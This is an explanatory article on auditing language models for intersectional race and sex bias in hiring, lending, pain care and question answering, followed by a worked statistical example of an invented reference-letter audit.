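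*Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, an earlier version of the paper, found a different pattern in the unaltered applications. GPT-3.5 gave Black and Hispanic applicants the top score more often than white applicants. White applicants were more likely to score at least 4, and the groups were nearly equally likely to score at least 3. The ratios between the groups' rates were all imprecise because there were few applicants. Removing names and pronouns changed these ratios little, probably because the ratios mostly reflected differences between the applicants.

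*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) is the largest hiring audit to include recent models. The researchers matched fictitious applicants to 6,006 real job postings and asked 14 models, at temperature zero, for a one-word answer on whether to call each applicant back. Each model judged 24,024 pairs that differed in race, and 13 of the models also judged 48,048 pairs that differed in sex. The researchers used McNemar's test and confidence intervals that accounted for several pairs sharing a posting.

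| Model | Released | White minus Black callback rate | Male minus female callback rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | May 2023 | +2.12 points | +1.92 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | July 2024 | −3.01 points | Not given here |
| GPT-4o mini | July 2024 | −0.61 points | Not given here |
| GPT-5.4 mini | March 2026 | −0.14 points (not significant) | +0.11 points (not significant) |

GPT-3.5 Turbo was the only model that significantly favoured white applicants or men. Of the 13 later models, nine significantly favoured Black applicants, seven of them after a Bonferroni correction. Ten of the 12 later models tested for sex favoured women, by up to 5.8 points. These disparities are for race and sex separately. Gao and colleagues created applicants in all four combinations of race and sex but did not report the callback rate for each combination.

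Kitahara and Yamaguchi reported results for combinations of race and sex in *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026). They had six models play job seekers of four races and two sexes and rate their interest in job advertisements from 1 to 10. When the wording subtly discouraged some applicants, Black personas had the lowest interest, averaging 6.80 for women and 6.78 for men. Men and women of the same race never differed by more than 0.16 points, and a test for interaction was not significant (p = 0.21).

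With 120 answers per combination, an unmatched comparison could reliably detect only interactions of about half a standard deviation or more, so the result does not rule out smaller ones. The test also examined how models imagine Black job seekers, who in this case turn away from the job themselves. A model used by an employer might still treat Black applicants well.

### Advice about named people

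The best-known evidence that Black women fare worst comes from a study of model advice rather than résumé screening. In *What's in a Name?*, Salinas, Haim and Nyarko (2025) asked GPT-4 for numbers about a named person, such as how much to offer for the person's used car, what starting salary to propose, or how likely the person was to win an election or a chess match. They put each of 40 names into 42 prompt templates and ran every combination 100 times, which gave 168,000 answers.

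Names associated with white men produced the most favourable numbers and names associated with Black women the least. The pattern held across most names in each group, so it was not due to a few outliers. GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, PaLM 2, Llama 3 70B and Mistral Large showed similar patterns, often with larger gaps. The researchers left sports out of the overall ranking because they had designed the sports prompts to elicit stereotypes that favour one race or the other. In the basketball prompts, GPT-4 favoured Black athletes.

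The ranking does not establish that race and sex interact, because their separate effects could add up to the same order. All the Black names had the surname Washington and all the white names Becker, so the audit cannot separate the effect of race from that of the two surnames. Combining prices, probabilities and salaries on one standardised scale gives each scenario a similar influence, although a lower salary may matter far more than a lower chance of winning at chess.

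Each scenario had three levels of detail. The lowest gave the model almost no information except the name. The next added a description of the item or person, which narrowed the gaps for bicycles and cars but created a racial gap for houses. GPT-4's explanations sometimes included the assumption that the white seller lived in a more expensive neighbourhood. Adding a relevant number, such as a car's estimated value or a candidate's previous salary, removed the gaps in most scenarios.

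### Lending

There is less evidence on lending. In a 2024 experiment, Donald Bowen and colleagues gave language models real mortgage applications in which they varied the applicant's race and credit score. In their main result, which is for race alone, the models recommended more denials and higher interest rates for Black applicants than for otherwise identical white ones, especially when credit scores were low. Instructing the models to make unbiased decisions removed the gap in approvals and reduced the gap in interest rates.

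In the more recent audit by Vohra and Ravikiran, none of the 36 planned comparisons, including those on lending, remained significant after correction. The audit's lending data are imprecise enough that this result is compatible with that of the 2024 experiment. The 2024 experiment also used different models and a different decision, so it is impossible to tell whether lending disparities have since disappeared.

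### Pain management

In November 2026, Young and Matthews published the most extensive audit of model decisions about pain care. They tested 17 models, including GPT-4.1 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, some with more than one setting, such as reasoning switched on or off, making 24 configurations in total. The test used six cases of their own and 50 published cases written by a clinician. Patients were Asian, Black, Hispanic or white, and men or women, and the prompt either stated this or gave only a name. The models rated each patient's pain from 0 to 10 and decided on treatment. The researchers analysed 58,080 responses and compared every other group with white men on the same case.

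Of 1,386 comparisons, 25 had p-values below 0.05 before correction, and none remained significant after a Benjamini-Hochberg correction across the study. Six remained significant after a Holm correction within their own configuration. In all six, the model rated a Black patient's pain slightly higher (by 0.15 to 0.17 points) or offered a Black patient an opioid more often (by about 10 percentage points).

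Equivalence tests on the 50 published cases showed that every difference in pain ratings was within about a quarter of a point of zero, which is stronger evidence than a failure to detect a difference. The evidence on opioids is weaker. In 9 of 238 comparisons, the data could not rule out a gap of 10 percentage points in how often the model offered opioids. Nine of the 17 configurations tested on these cases also offered opioids to at least 95% of white men, so other groups could not have been offered them much more often.

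Young and Matthews also measured a noise floor, which is how often a model's answer changes when the same prompt is run again. When the patient's identity was changed too, this rate rose by a median of only half a percentage point. In an earlier triage audit by the same researchers, switching the patient's gender changed 9.9% to 43.8% of answers, depending on the model. In a separate study of clinical agents, however, 2.5% to 23.7% of answers changed with an unchanged prompt.

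The recommended opioid dose depended far more on which model a hospital chose than on who the patient was. Across models, the share of white men for whom the high dose was recommended ranged from 6% to 93%. Equal recommendations across groups in this audit therefore don't show that the recommendations were good.

### Question answering

Multiple-choice questions have known correct answers, but auditors have little to compare when models don't guess. *Intersectional Fairness in Large Language Models* (Boufaied, de Souza Santos and Barcomb, 2026) tested six models on 8,112 questions from BBQ, an established benchmark of social bias. One question describes a Black man and a white woman walking past and asks who was trying to buy drugs. As in the Japanese test inter-JBBQ, the right answer to the ambiguous questions is "unknown", and the rest include a sentence that settles the answer. The questions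 combined race with either gender or occupation, with occupation used as a proxy for social class.

On the ambiguous questions about race and gender, five of the six models answered "unknown" at least 99% of the time. A model at 99% would have given another answer to about 26 of the 2,616 questions. The benchmark has 15 labels for race and ethnicity and two genders, so if all 30 combinations appear, that is an average of less than one such answer per subgroup.

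The fairness measures became unreliable as a result. GPT-4o, whose accuracy rounds to 100%, had an infinite differential fairness score because it gave so few answers other than "unknown" that some subgroups had a rate of zero. Claude Sonnet 4 answered only "unknown" and scored a perfect 0. Subgroup fairness was close to zero for every model, but this measure weights each subgroup by its size, so with 30 equal subgroups it stays below about 0.03 however badly a model treats one of them.

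On questions about race and class that included a sentence settling the answer, every model was more accurate when the right answer fitted a stereotype. GPT-4o was right 79% of the time when the answer fitted a stereotype and 67% when it did not.

For race and gender, Boufaied and colleagues report that five models had a strong tendency towards stereotyped answers, with bias scores between 0.94 and 0.99. They also report that these models were more accurate when the correct answer went against a stereotype, which is hard to reconcile with such high scores. For all six models, the bias score is identical to the accuracy on counter-stereotypical questions. This suggests an error in the calculation or the table, so the claim of a strong tendency should be checked before anyone relies on it.

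The researchers also ran 448 of the questions 20 times on each model. Llama 3 8B gave its most common answer in 73% of runs on average, and Gemma 3 in 99.7%. Llama 3 made a stereotyped error at least once in 20 runs on all 112 ambiguous questions that implied wrongdoing, Gemini 2.5 Flash on 12 and Claude Sonnet 4 on none. Counting questions this way exaggerates rare errors, because a model with a 5% chance of a stereotyped answer on each run would fail 64% of the questions.

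Another way to deal with sparse answers is to measure a model's confidence. The WinoIdentity benchmark (2025) has 245,700 prompts in which a model must work out whom a pronoun refers to. It adds labels such as race, age or body type to one of the people and combines them with gender. In five models, confidence differed between groups by up to 40%, and it was lowest for people with two disadvantaged characteristics in roles that went against stereotypes. But confidence also fell when the label described a privileged group, so part of the drop comes from adding any label.

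### The same models on different tasks

Several candidate explanations could account for the conflict between these audits, and the task has the strongest support.

| Audit | Task | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson and Caliskan | Match résumés to jobs | Black men | White men and women |
| An and colleagues | Score résumés | Black men | Black women |
| Gaebler and colleagues | Rate teaching applicants | Men; white applicants | Women; minorities |
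| Gao and colleagues, models since 2024 | Decide on callbacks | Men; white applicants, or no gap | Women; Black applicants, or no gap |
| Salinas and colleagues | Estimate prices, pay and odds | Black women | White men |
| Young and Matthews | Assess pain | No consistent gap | No consistent gap |

An's team and Salinas and colleagues both audited GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B, though perhaps in different versions. All three models favoured women, Black and white, when scoring résumés, but gave Black women poor outcomes when estimating prices, salaries and chances of winning. A general bias for or against Black women in each model could not produce both results.

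A plausible reason is that the two tasks require different kinds of judgement. A résumé score is a judgement of merit, and after a model's initial training, developers train it not to let race or sex lower such scores. Gaebler and colleagues suspect that this later training causes the small advantages they found, but did not test this. An opening offer for a car depends on a guess about what the seller will accept, which leaves more room for stereotypes about wealth. Having the same model score a résumé and propose a salary under the same set of names could test this explanation. If it is right, Black women might get more interviews but lower offers.

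The hiring audits also agree more than their headlines suggest. Every generative model in the PNAS Nexus paper favoured women, as did most of the later models in the audit by Gao and colleagues. The main exception among the more recent results is from Wilson and Caliskan, who tested embedding models, which do not make or explain decisions.

### Realism and the information in the prompt

The advantage for women in hiring appeared with invented résumés, with short applicant profiles and with the real applications from Texas, so unrealistic prompts do not explain it. Realism could still affect the size of a gap or the results for race. When Wilson and Caliskan cut their résumés to a name and a job title, the share of tests that favoured Black names rose from about 9% to 33%.

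The kind of information in the prompt seems to matter more than its realism. Numbers in the prompt removed most gaps in the audit by Salinas and colleagues, and Young and Matthews saw a similar effect in a medical pilot. Each patient in the pilot stated a pain rating, and two of the four models repeated that rating every time, so their answers could not differ between groups. The researchers removed the ratings from the main study because a null result from the pilot would have revealed nothing about the models' own judgement.

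The form of the answer can also create a gap between groups. Young and Matthews note that in the audit by Vohra and Ravikiran, whether the model rated or ranked applicants affected the results about as much as the applicants' demographics did. A model that rates almost everyone 4 out of 5 may show no disparity until it has to rank them and put someone last.

### Names as a cause of conflicting results

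The choice of names reversed the racial result for embedding models, and it could have had similar effects in other audits that used a single list. Even one name can change a result. In the pain audit, Google's Gemma 3 12B rated every other group's pain slightly higher than white men's when only names signalled identity. Most of the difference came from Greg Baker, one of the two white men. The other groups' ratings averaged 0.13 points higher than his, but only 0.01 points higher than Todd Walsh's. An audit with Greg Baker as its only white man would have reported a small bias against white men.

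Names are a less convincing explanation for the Texas application results, because answers were similar across the 20 names used for each group. In the pain audit, all six differences that remained significant after correction within a configuration came from prompts that stated race and sex rather than using names.

### Older and newer models

The audit by Gao and colleagues is the best evidence that model generation matters, because every model answered the same prompts about the same applicants. Gaps in favour of white applicants and men appeared only in the oldest model, GPT-3.5 Turbo. However, it was the only model from 2023, so the gaps could be peculiar to it rather than typical of its generation.

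Results for GPT-3.5 also vary widely between audits. It favoured white applicants and men in the test by Gao and colleagues, women and minorities in the Texas applications, and Black women over everyone else in the scores collected by An and colleagues. OpenAI updated the model several times, which may explain some of the variation. But *Asking an AI for salary negotiation advice is a matter of concern* cites two résumé audits of the same June 2023 version, one of which found extensive racial and gender bias while the other found neither, so the updates cannot explain all of it.

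In medicine, the study that published the 50 pain cases found significant differences between combinations of race and sex in GPT-2 and GPT-3. The 2026 pain audit found no such differences, which fits the view that newer models are less biased on this task, although the two studies used different statistical tests. Most of the OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models in the 2026 hiring and pain audits were small and cheap, so the results may not apply to those companies' largest models.

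### Baselines and missing subgroups

The same scores can support several conclusions, depending on which groups are compared. All the differences below come from the GPT-3.5 scores that An and colleagues collected.

| Comparison | Difference in score |
|---|---|
| Women and Black men, together, against white men | +0.10 |
| Women against men | +0.45 |
| Black against white applicants | −0.07 |
| Black women against white women | +0.16 |
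| Black men against white men | −0.30 |
| Black men against Black women | −0.68 |

The first row suggests that the model favours minorities, and the third suggests that race hardly matters. Neither row shows the penalty for Black men. The overall gap between Black and white applicants is small because an advantage for Black women over white women offsets much of that penalty.

The audits by Gao and colleagues and Gaebler and colleagues therefore do not contradict the finding about Black men. If Black women had scored another 0.2 points higher in the data above, Black applicants as a whole would have scored higher than white applicants, while Black men would still have trailed white men by the same amount. Both teams created applications for every combination of race and sex, so they could settle the question by publishing the separate rates, without running any new prompts.

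Some audits use an application with no name as the baseline. In *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025), a Gemini model gave a poorly qualified applicant lower scores with a Black, Hispanic or white name than with no name. A Claude model gave a well-qualified applicant higher scores when a man's or a woman's name was added. An auditor who tested only Black names against the nameless version could mistake the Gemini result for racial bias, although white names lowered the score too. The nameless version shows whether adding a name changes the score, but a claim about discrimination needs a comparison between names.

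## A complete audit worked through with numbers

This example audit and its results are invented. A company offers managers a language model that drafts reference letters. An auditor wants to know whether the model recommends some applicants less readily because of their race and sex.

Two official documents on testing models deal mainly with tests of ability, but the order of steps they give also works for a bias audit. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026), a guide from nine countries and the European Union, starts with the purpose of the test and a precise definition of what it measures. The evaluator then designs the procedure and runs it. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes a draft from the US standards agency that adds a final stage for analysis and reporting.

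### The claim and the outcome

The auditor first writes down the claim that, for the same job and the same record, the model gives applicants of some combinations of race and sex an unreserved recommendation less often than others. The codebook counts a letter as unreserved only if it recommends the applicant and contains no sentence expressing doubt, such as "She is unlikely to become a superstar, but she is very solid." The rule is this strict because, according to research cited in *Why so Few, Still?*, an article about women of colour in academia, one such sentence in an otherwise positive letter lowered readers' ratings of a candidate's competence. The auditor counts a refusal to write a letter as a failure to recommend.

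Choosing a single outcome in advance avoids the risk of chance findings that comes with testing many, a problem in a real audit of reference letters. Mao, Glenn and colleagues (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Show Gender Bias When Drafting Letters of Recommendation*, had ChatGPT-5.0 write 30 letters for a surgical trainee named Hannah and 30 matching letters for one named Eric. They compared the letters on 30 measures of wording, not counting two that served as checks. Three differences had p-values below 0.05, the smallest being 0.005, but chance alone would produce one or two. None is significant after a Holm correction, which would require the smallest p-value to be below 0.0017. When they called both applicants Alex and changed only the pronouns, all three differences disappeared and a new one appeared.

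Wan and Chang (2024), in *White Men Lead, Black Women Help?*, studied race and gender together. Three models wrote reference letters from 2,400 prompts, and a classifier labelled sentences as "agentic" (leading, initiating) or "communal" (caring, helping). Wan and Chang report that bias was much greater for combined groups than for race or gender alone. In the reference letters, however, two of the three models had a higher bias score for gender alone. The score is also a variance between groups, so sampling noise inflates it. The auditor in the example instead publishes a separate rate for each group.

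### Prompts, names and a written plan

The auditor writes 60 job prompts, each with an applicant's record, and chooses 80 names, ten for each of eight cells. The model writes one letter for every combination of prompt and name, so there are 600 letters per cell and 4,800 in total.

Using many prompts is worth the effort. *BiAxisBias* (Gan, Dong and Li, 2026) compared ways of allocating the same number of queries. When all the queries used one template, the bias score differed from a broader reference measurement by an average of 10.6 percentage points. Drawing queries at random from the full range of templates reduced the average difference to 1.9 points.

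The names need matching for age and popularity. *Name-Bias in Large Language Models* (Bhetwal, Mert and Whitehouse, 2026) analyzed 300,000 answers from six models and found that the models preferred older and more popular names, and that both preferences were stronger than the preference for white names. Comparing rare, recent Black names with common, older white ones could therefore produce a gap that has little to do with race.

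The auditor leaves the temperature at the company's usual setting. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* advises against lowering it to reduce noise, because doing so changes the model's behaviour and can turn random variation among answers to the same prompt into larger differences between prompts.

Before generating any letters for the audit, the auditor records these decisions with a date:

| Decision | Choice in the invented audit |
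|---|---|
| Outcome | Unreserved recommendation, as defined in the codebook |
| Materials | 60 prompts and 80 names, none dropped later |
| Model | One named version at the company's settings |
| Unreadable output | One retry, then counted as missing and reported by cell |
| Comparison group | Whichever cell has the highest rate |
| Tests | Seven comparisons at the 5% level with a Holm correction |
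| Interaction | Black and white applicants, in percentage points |
| Size that matters | An impact ratio below 0.8 |
| Labelling | A judge model, checked by people in every cell |

The fifth decision follows New York's rules for hiring software, but it is a mistake because it specifies how to choose the comparison group rather than which group to use.

A written plan matters more for language models than for many other experiments because rerunning a model is easy. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) used tasks with no real effect and found that, in about 73% of cases, a setting that produced a false finding on one model did not do so on the next model released. The paper therefore recommends committing to a plan and then running it on a model that did not exist when the plan was written. An auditor of a particular company's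 product cannot do that, but can develop the prompts and codebook on a different model and run the final version once on the company's.

### The results

The judge model labels the letters. The last two columns test each cell against white women, the group with the highest rate.

| Cell | Unreserved, out of 600 | Rate | Impact ratio | z, letters treated as independent | z, design effect of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
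| White women | 426 | 71% | 1 | – | – |
| White men | 420 | 70% | 0.99 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Asian men | 414 | 69% | 0.97 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Hispanic men | 411 | 68.5% | 0.96 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Black men | 408 | 68% | 0.96 | 1.1 | 0.6 |
| Asian women | 402 | 67% | 0.94 | 1.5 | 0.7 |
| Hispanic women | 396 | 66% | 0.93 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Black women | 330 | 55% | 0.775 | 5.7 | 2.9 |

An audit of race alone would compare 61.5% for Black applicants with 70.5% for white applicants, a ratio of 0.87. An audit of sex alone would compare 64.8% for women with 68.9% for men, a ratio of 0.94. Both ratios pass the four-fifths rule. The ratio of Black women's rate to white women's is 0.775, which fails. The overall racial gap comes mostly from Black women, since Black men trail white men by only two percentage points.

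The z values use the pooled test from "The four-fifths rule in employment and lending". The first set ignores the clustering of letters by prompt and name, and the second allows for it with the design effect from "Sample size and statistical power". A design effect of 4 makes 600 letters only as informative as 150 independent ones and halves every z. A correlation of 0.05 among the 60 letters under each name would give a design effect of almost 4. Clustering multiplied the variance by about 1.2 to 9.3 on three benchmarks in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*.

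A real auditor would estimate the design effect instead of assuming it. One option is a mixed model, which separates the variation between prompts from the variation between names. NIST found that such models often measure uncertainty more precisely than current techniques. In the invented data, a design effect of 4 may be too cautious. With that design effect, the rates of equally treated cells would have a standard deviation of about 3.8 points, but the standard deviation across the seven cells other than Black women is only 1.7 points.

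With the design effect of 4, the gap between Black and white women has a p-value of 0.004. Under the Holm procedure from "Testing many subgroups at once", the smallest of seven p-values must be below 0.0071, so the gap remains significant, and no other comparison is close to significance.

The ratio itself is much less certain. Its 95% interval runs from about 0.65 to 0.92, so the audit has not established that the true ratio is below 0.8. Even if all the letters were independent, the interval would be 0.71 to 0.85. If the observed ratio stayed at 0.775, the audit would need about 30 times as much independent data to bring the whole interval below 0.8.

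The interaction defined in "When a disparity is intersectional" is (55 − 68) − (71 − 70) = −14 points. Adding the separate effects of race and sex predicts a rate of 69% for Black women, and multiplying them gives almost the same figure, so the choice of scale does not matter here. The interaction's z is 3.7 if the letters are independent, 2.6 with a design effect of 2, and 1.8 with a design effect of 4. The last is not significant, so significance depends on how much the letters resemble one another. At a design effect of 4, the audit had only about a 45% chance of detecting an interaction of 14 points.

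### The choice of comparison group

White women became the comparison group only because they had the highest rate, one point above white men. The Holm correction adjusts for making seven comparisons but not for choosing the comparison group from the results. The table shows other ways to test the same data, all with a design effect of 4.

| Test | p-value | Must be below | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
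| Black women and white women | 0.004 | 0.0071 | Yes |
| The same, comparing average rates for the 20 names | 0.01 | 0.0071 | No |
| Black women and white men | 0.0073 | 0.0071 | No, barely |
| Largest gap among all eight cells | About 0.06 | 0.05 | No, barely |
| Black women and the other seven cells combined | 0.001 | 0.0063 | Yes |

The second test accounts for the small number of names. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, cites a standard minimum of about 50 clusters for clustered standard errors. With 11 to 20 clusters, a nominal 5% test gives false positives 8% to 12% of the time. If names are the main source of clustering, each pair of cells has only 20 clusters.

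If the auditor had fixed white men as the comparison group, as Young and Matthews did, the result would have narrowly missed significance. The fourth test, a permutation test, moves whole names between cells. About 5% of shuffles would give a gap above 16.5 points, and the observed gap is 16.

The last test compares each of the eight cells with all the others, using a significance threshold of 0.05 divided by eight, so it does not depend on which group came first. Black women's rate is 13.5 points below the 68.5% average of the others, so the evidence that they fare worse than the rest is stronger than the evidence about any one comparison group. The auditor would still have to disclose that this test was not in the plan.

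### Whether the judge model could explain the gap

The 16-point gap might come from the judge rather than the letters. If the model actually gives Black and white women unreserved recommendations equally often, the judge would have to correctly label only about 77% as many of those letters for Black women as for white women to produce rates of 55% and 71%. This assumes that it seldom labels a reserved letter as unreserved. A bias that large should be easy to find with hand labels.

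A much smaller bias in the judge could change the verdicts that depend on a threshold. If the judge caught 97% as many recommendations for Black women, correcting for this would raise the ratio to 0.8. At 98%, the corrected gap would be close to failing the Holm test.

People therefore label a random sample from every cell without seeing the names or pronouns. Suppose they find that the judge correctly identified 95% of the unreserved recommendations for white women and 90% of those for Black women, and wrongly accepted 5% of the reserved letters for both groups. Correcting for these errors, using the method in "Errors made by whoever labels the text", gives rates of 73.3% and 58.8%. A gap of 14.5 points remains, but the ratio is now 0.80.

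The correction is also uncertain. A sample of 150 letters about Black women would contain roughly 85 unreserved ones, enough to measure the judge's catch rate to within about six percentage points. That would be precise enough to rule out the 77% explanation, but not to determine whether the ratio is above or below 0.8.

Labelling letters from every cell matters because a judge's accuracy can vary widely. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had judge models mark two models' answers to biology questions. On an accuracy scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect, one judge scored 0.09 on one model's answers and 0.38 on the other's. Applying one set of error rates to both models could make the better one look significantly worse.

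### A separate verdict on each claim

The figures below use the judge's labels without the hypothetical correction.

| Claim | Estimate and 95% interval | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Women's ratio to men is below 0.8 | 0.94 (0.87 to 1.02) | Ruled out |
| Black applicants' ratio to white applicants is below 0.8 | 0.87 (0.78 to 0.98) | Unlikely, but not ruled out |
| Black women do worse than the other cells combined | 13.5 points (5 to 22) | Supported, though the test was unplanned |
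| Black women do worse than white women | 16 points (5 to 27) | Passes the planned test, but depends on the choice of comparison group |
| Black women's ratio to white women is below 0.8 | 0.775 (0.65 to 0.92) | Observed ratio fails the rule, but the true ratio is uncertain |
| Race and sex interact | −14 points (−29 to 1) | Suggested, not established |
| The letters cost Black women jobs | Not measured | Unknown |

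The company could reasonably start looking for the cause before it has proof of an interaction. A public statement that the model violates the four-fifths rule would need more care, because the rule applies to employment decisions and the model only writes letters that may influence them.

### What to report

New York City's rules require the published summary of a hiring audit to include at least the source of the data, the number of candidates, the number in an unknown category, and the rates and impact ratios for all categories (Mufson, Moss and Lamm, 2023, *10 Ways NYC AI Discrimination Rules May Affect Employers*). A summary of the invented audit with only these items would include the 0.775 but not its interval or the judge's errors.

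The auditor should therefore publish the counts for all eight cells, the numbers of prompts and names, and the z values with and without the design effect. For each cell, the report also needs the judge's error rates and the counts of refusals and unreadable outputs. Young and Matthews tested whether unreadable answers were more common for some patients than others. They also saved every response before extracting its answer, which lets others repeat the analysis. The auditor should release the letters, names, prompts, codebook, model version and dates.

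The report should separate what the auditor planned from what came later. Young and Matthews state that they did not preregister their audit and that they finalized their hypotheses for the first of its two studies after seeing the results. Vohra and Ravikiran ran five extra analyses after their main one and kept them separate from the 36 planned comparisons. In the invented audit, the comparison with the other seven cells belongs in a section of unplanned tests.

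The next step is a second audit with new names and prompts. The auditor would choose white women as the comparison group in advance and test the gap between them and Black women once, at the ordinary 5% level. Testing the interaction as well requires only the four Black and white cells. With 24 new names per cell and 60 new prompts, the model would write 5,760 letters. If names cause most of the clustering, this design would have about an 80% chance of detecting an interaction of 14 points. The true interaction may well be smaller, so the auditor should use more than 24 names per cell if possible.
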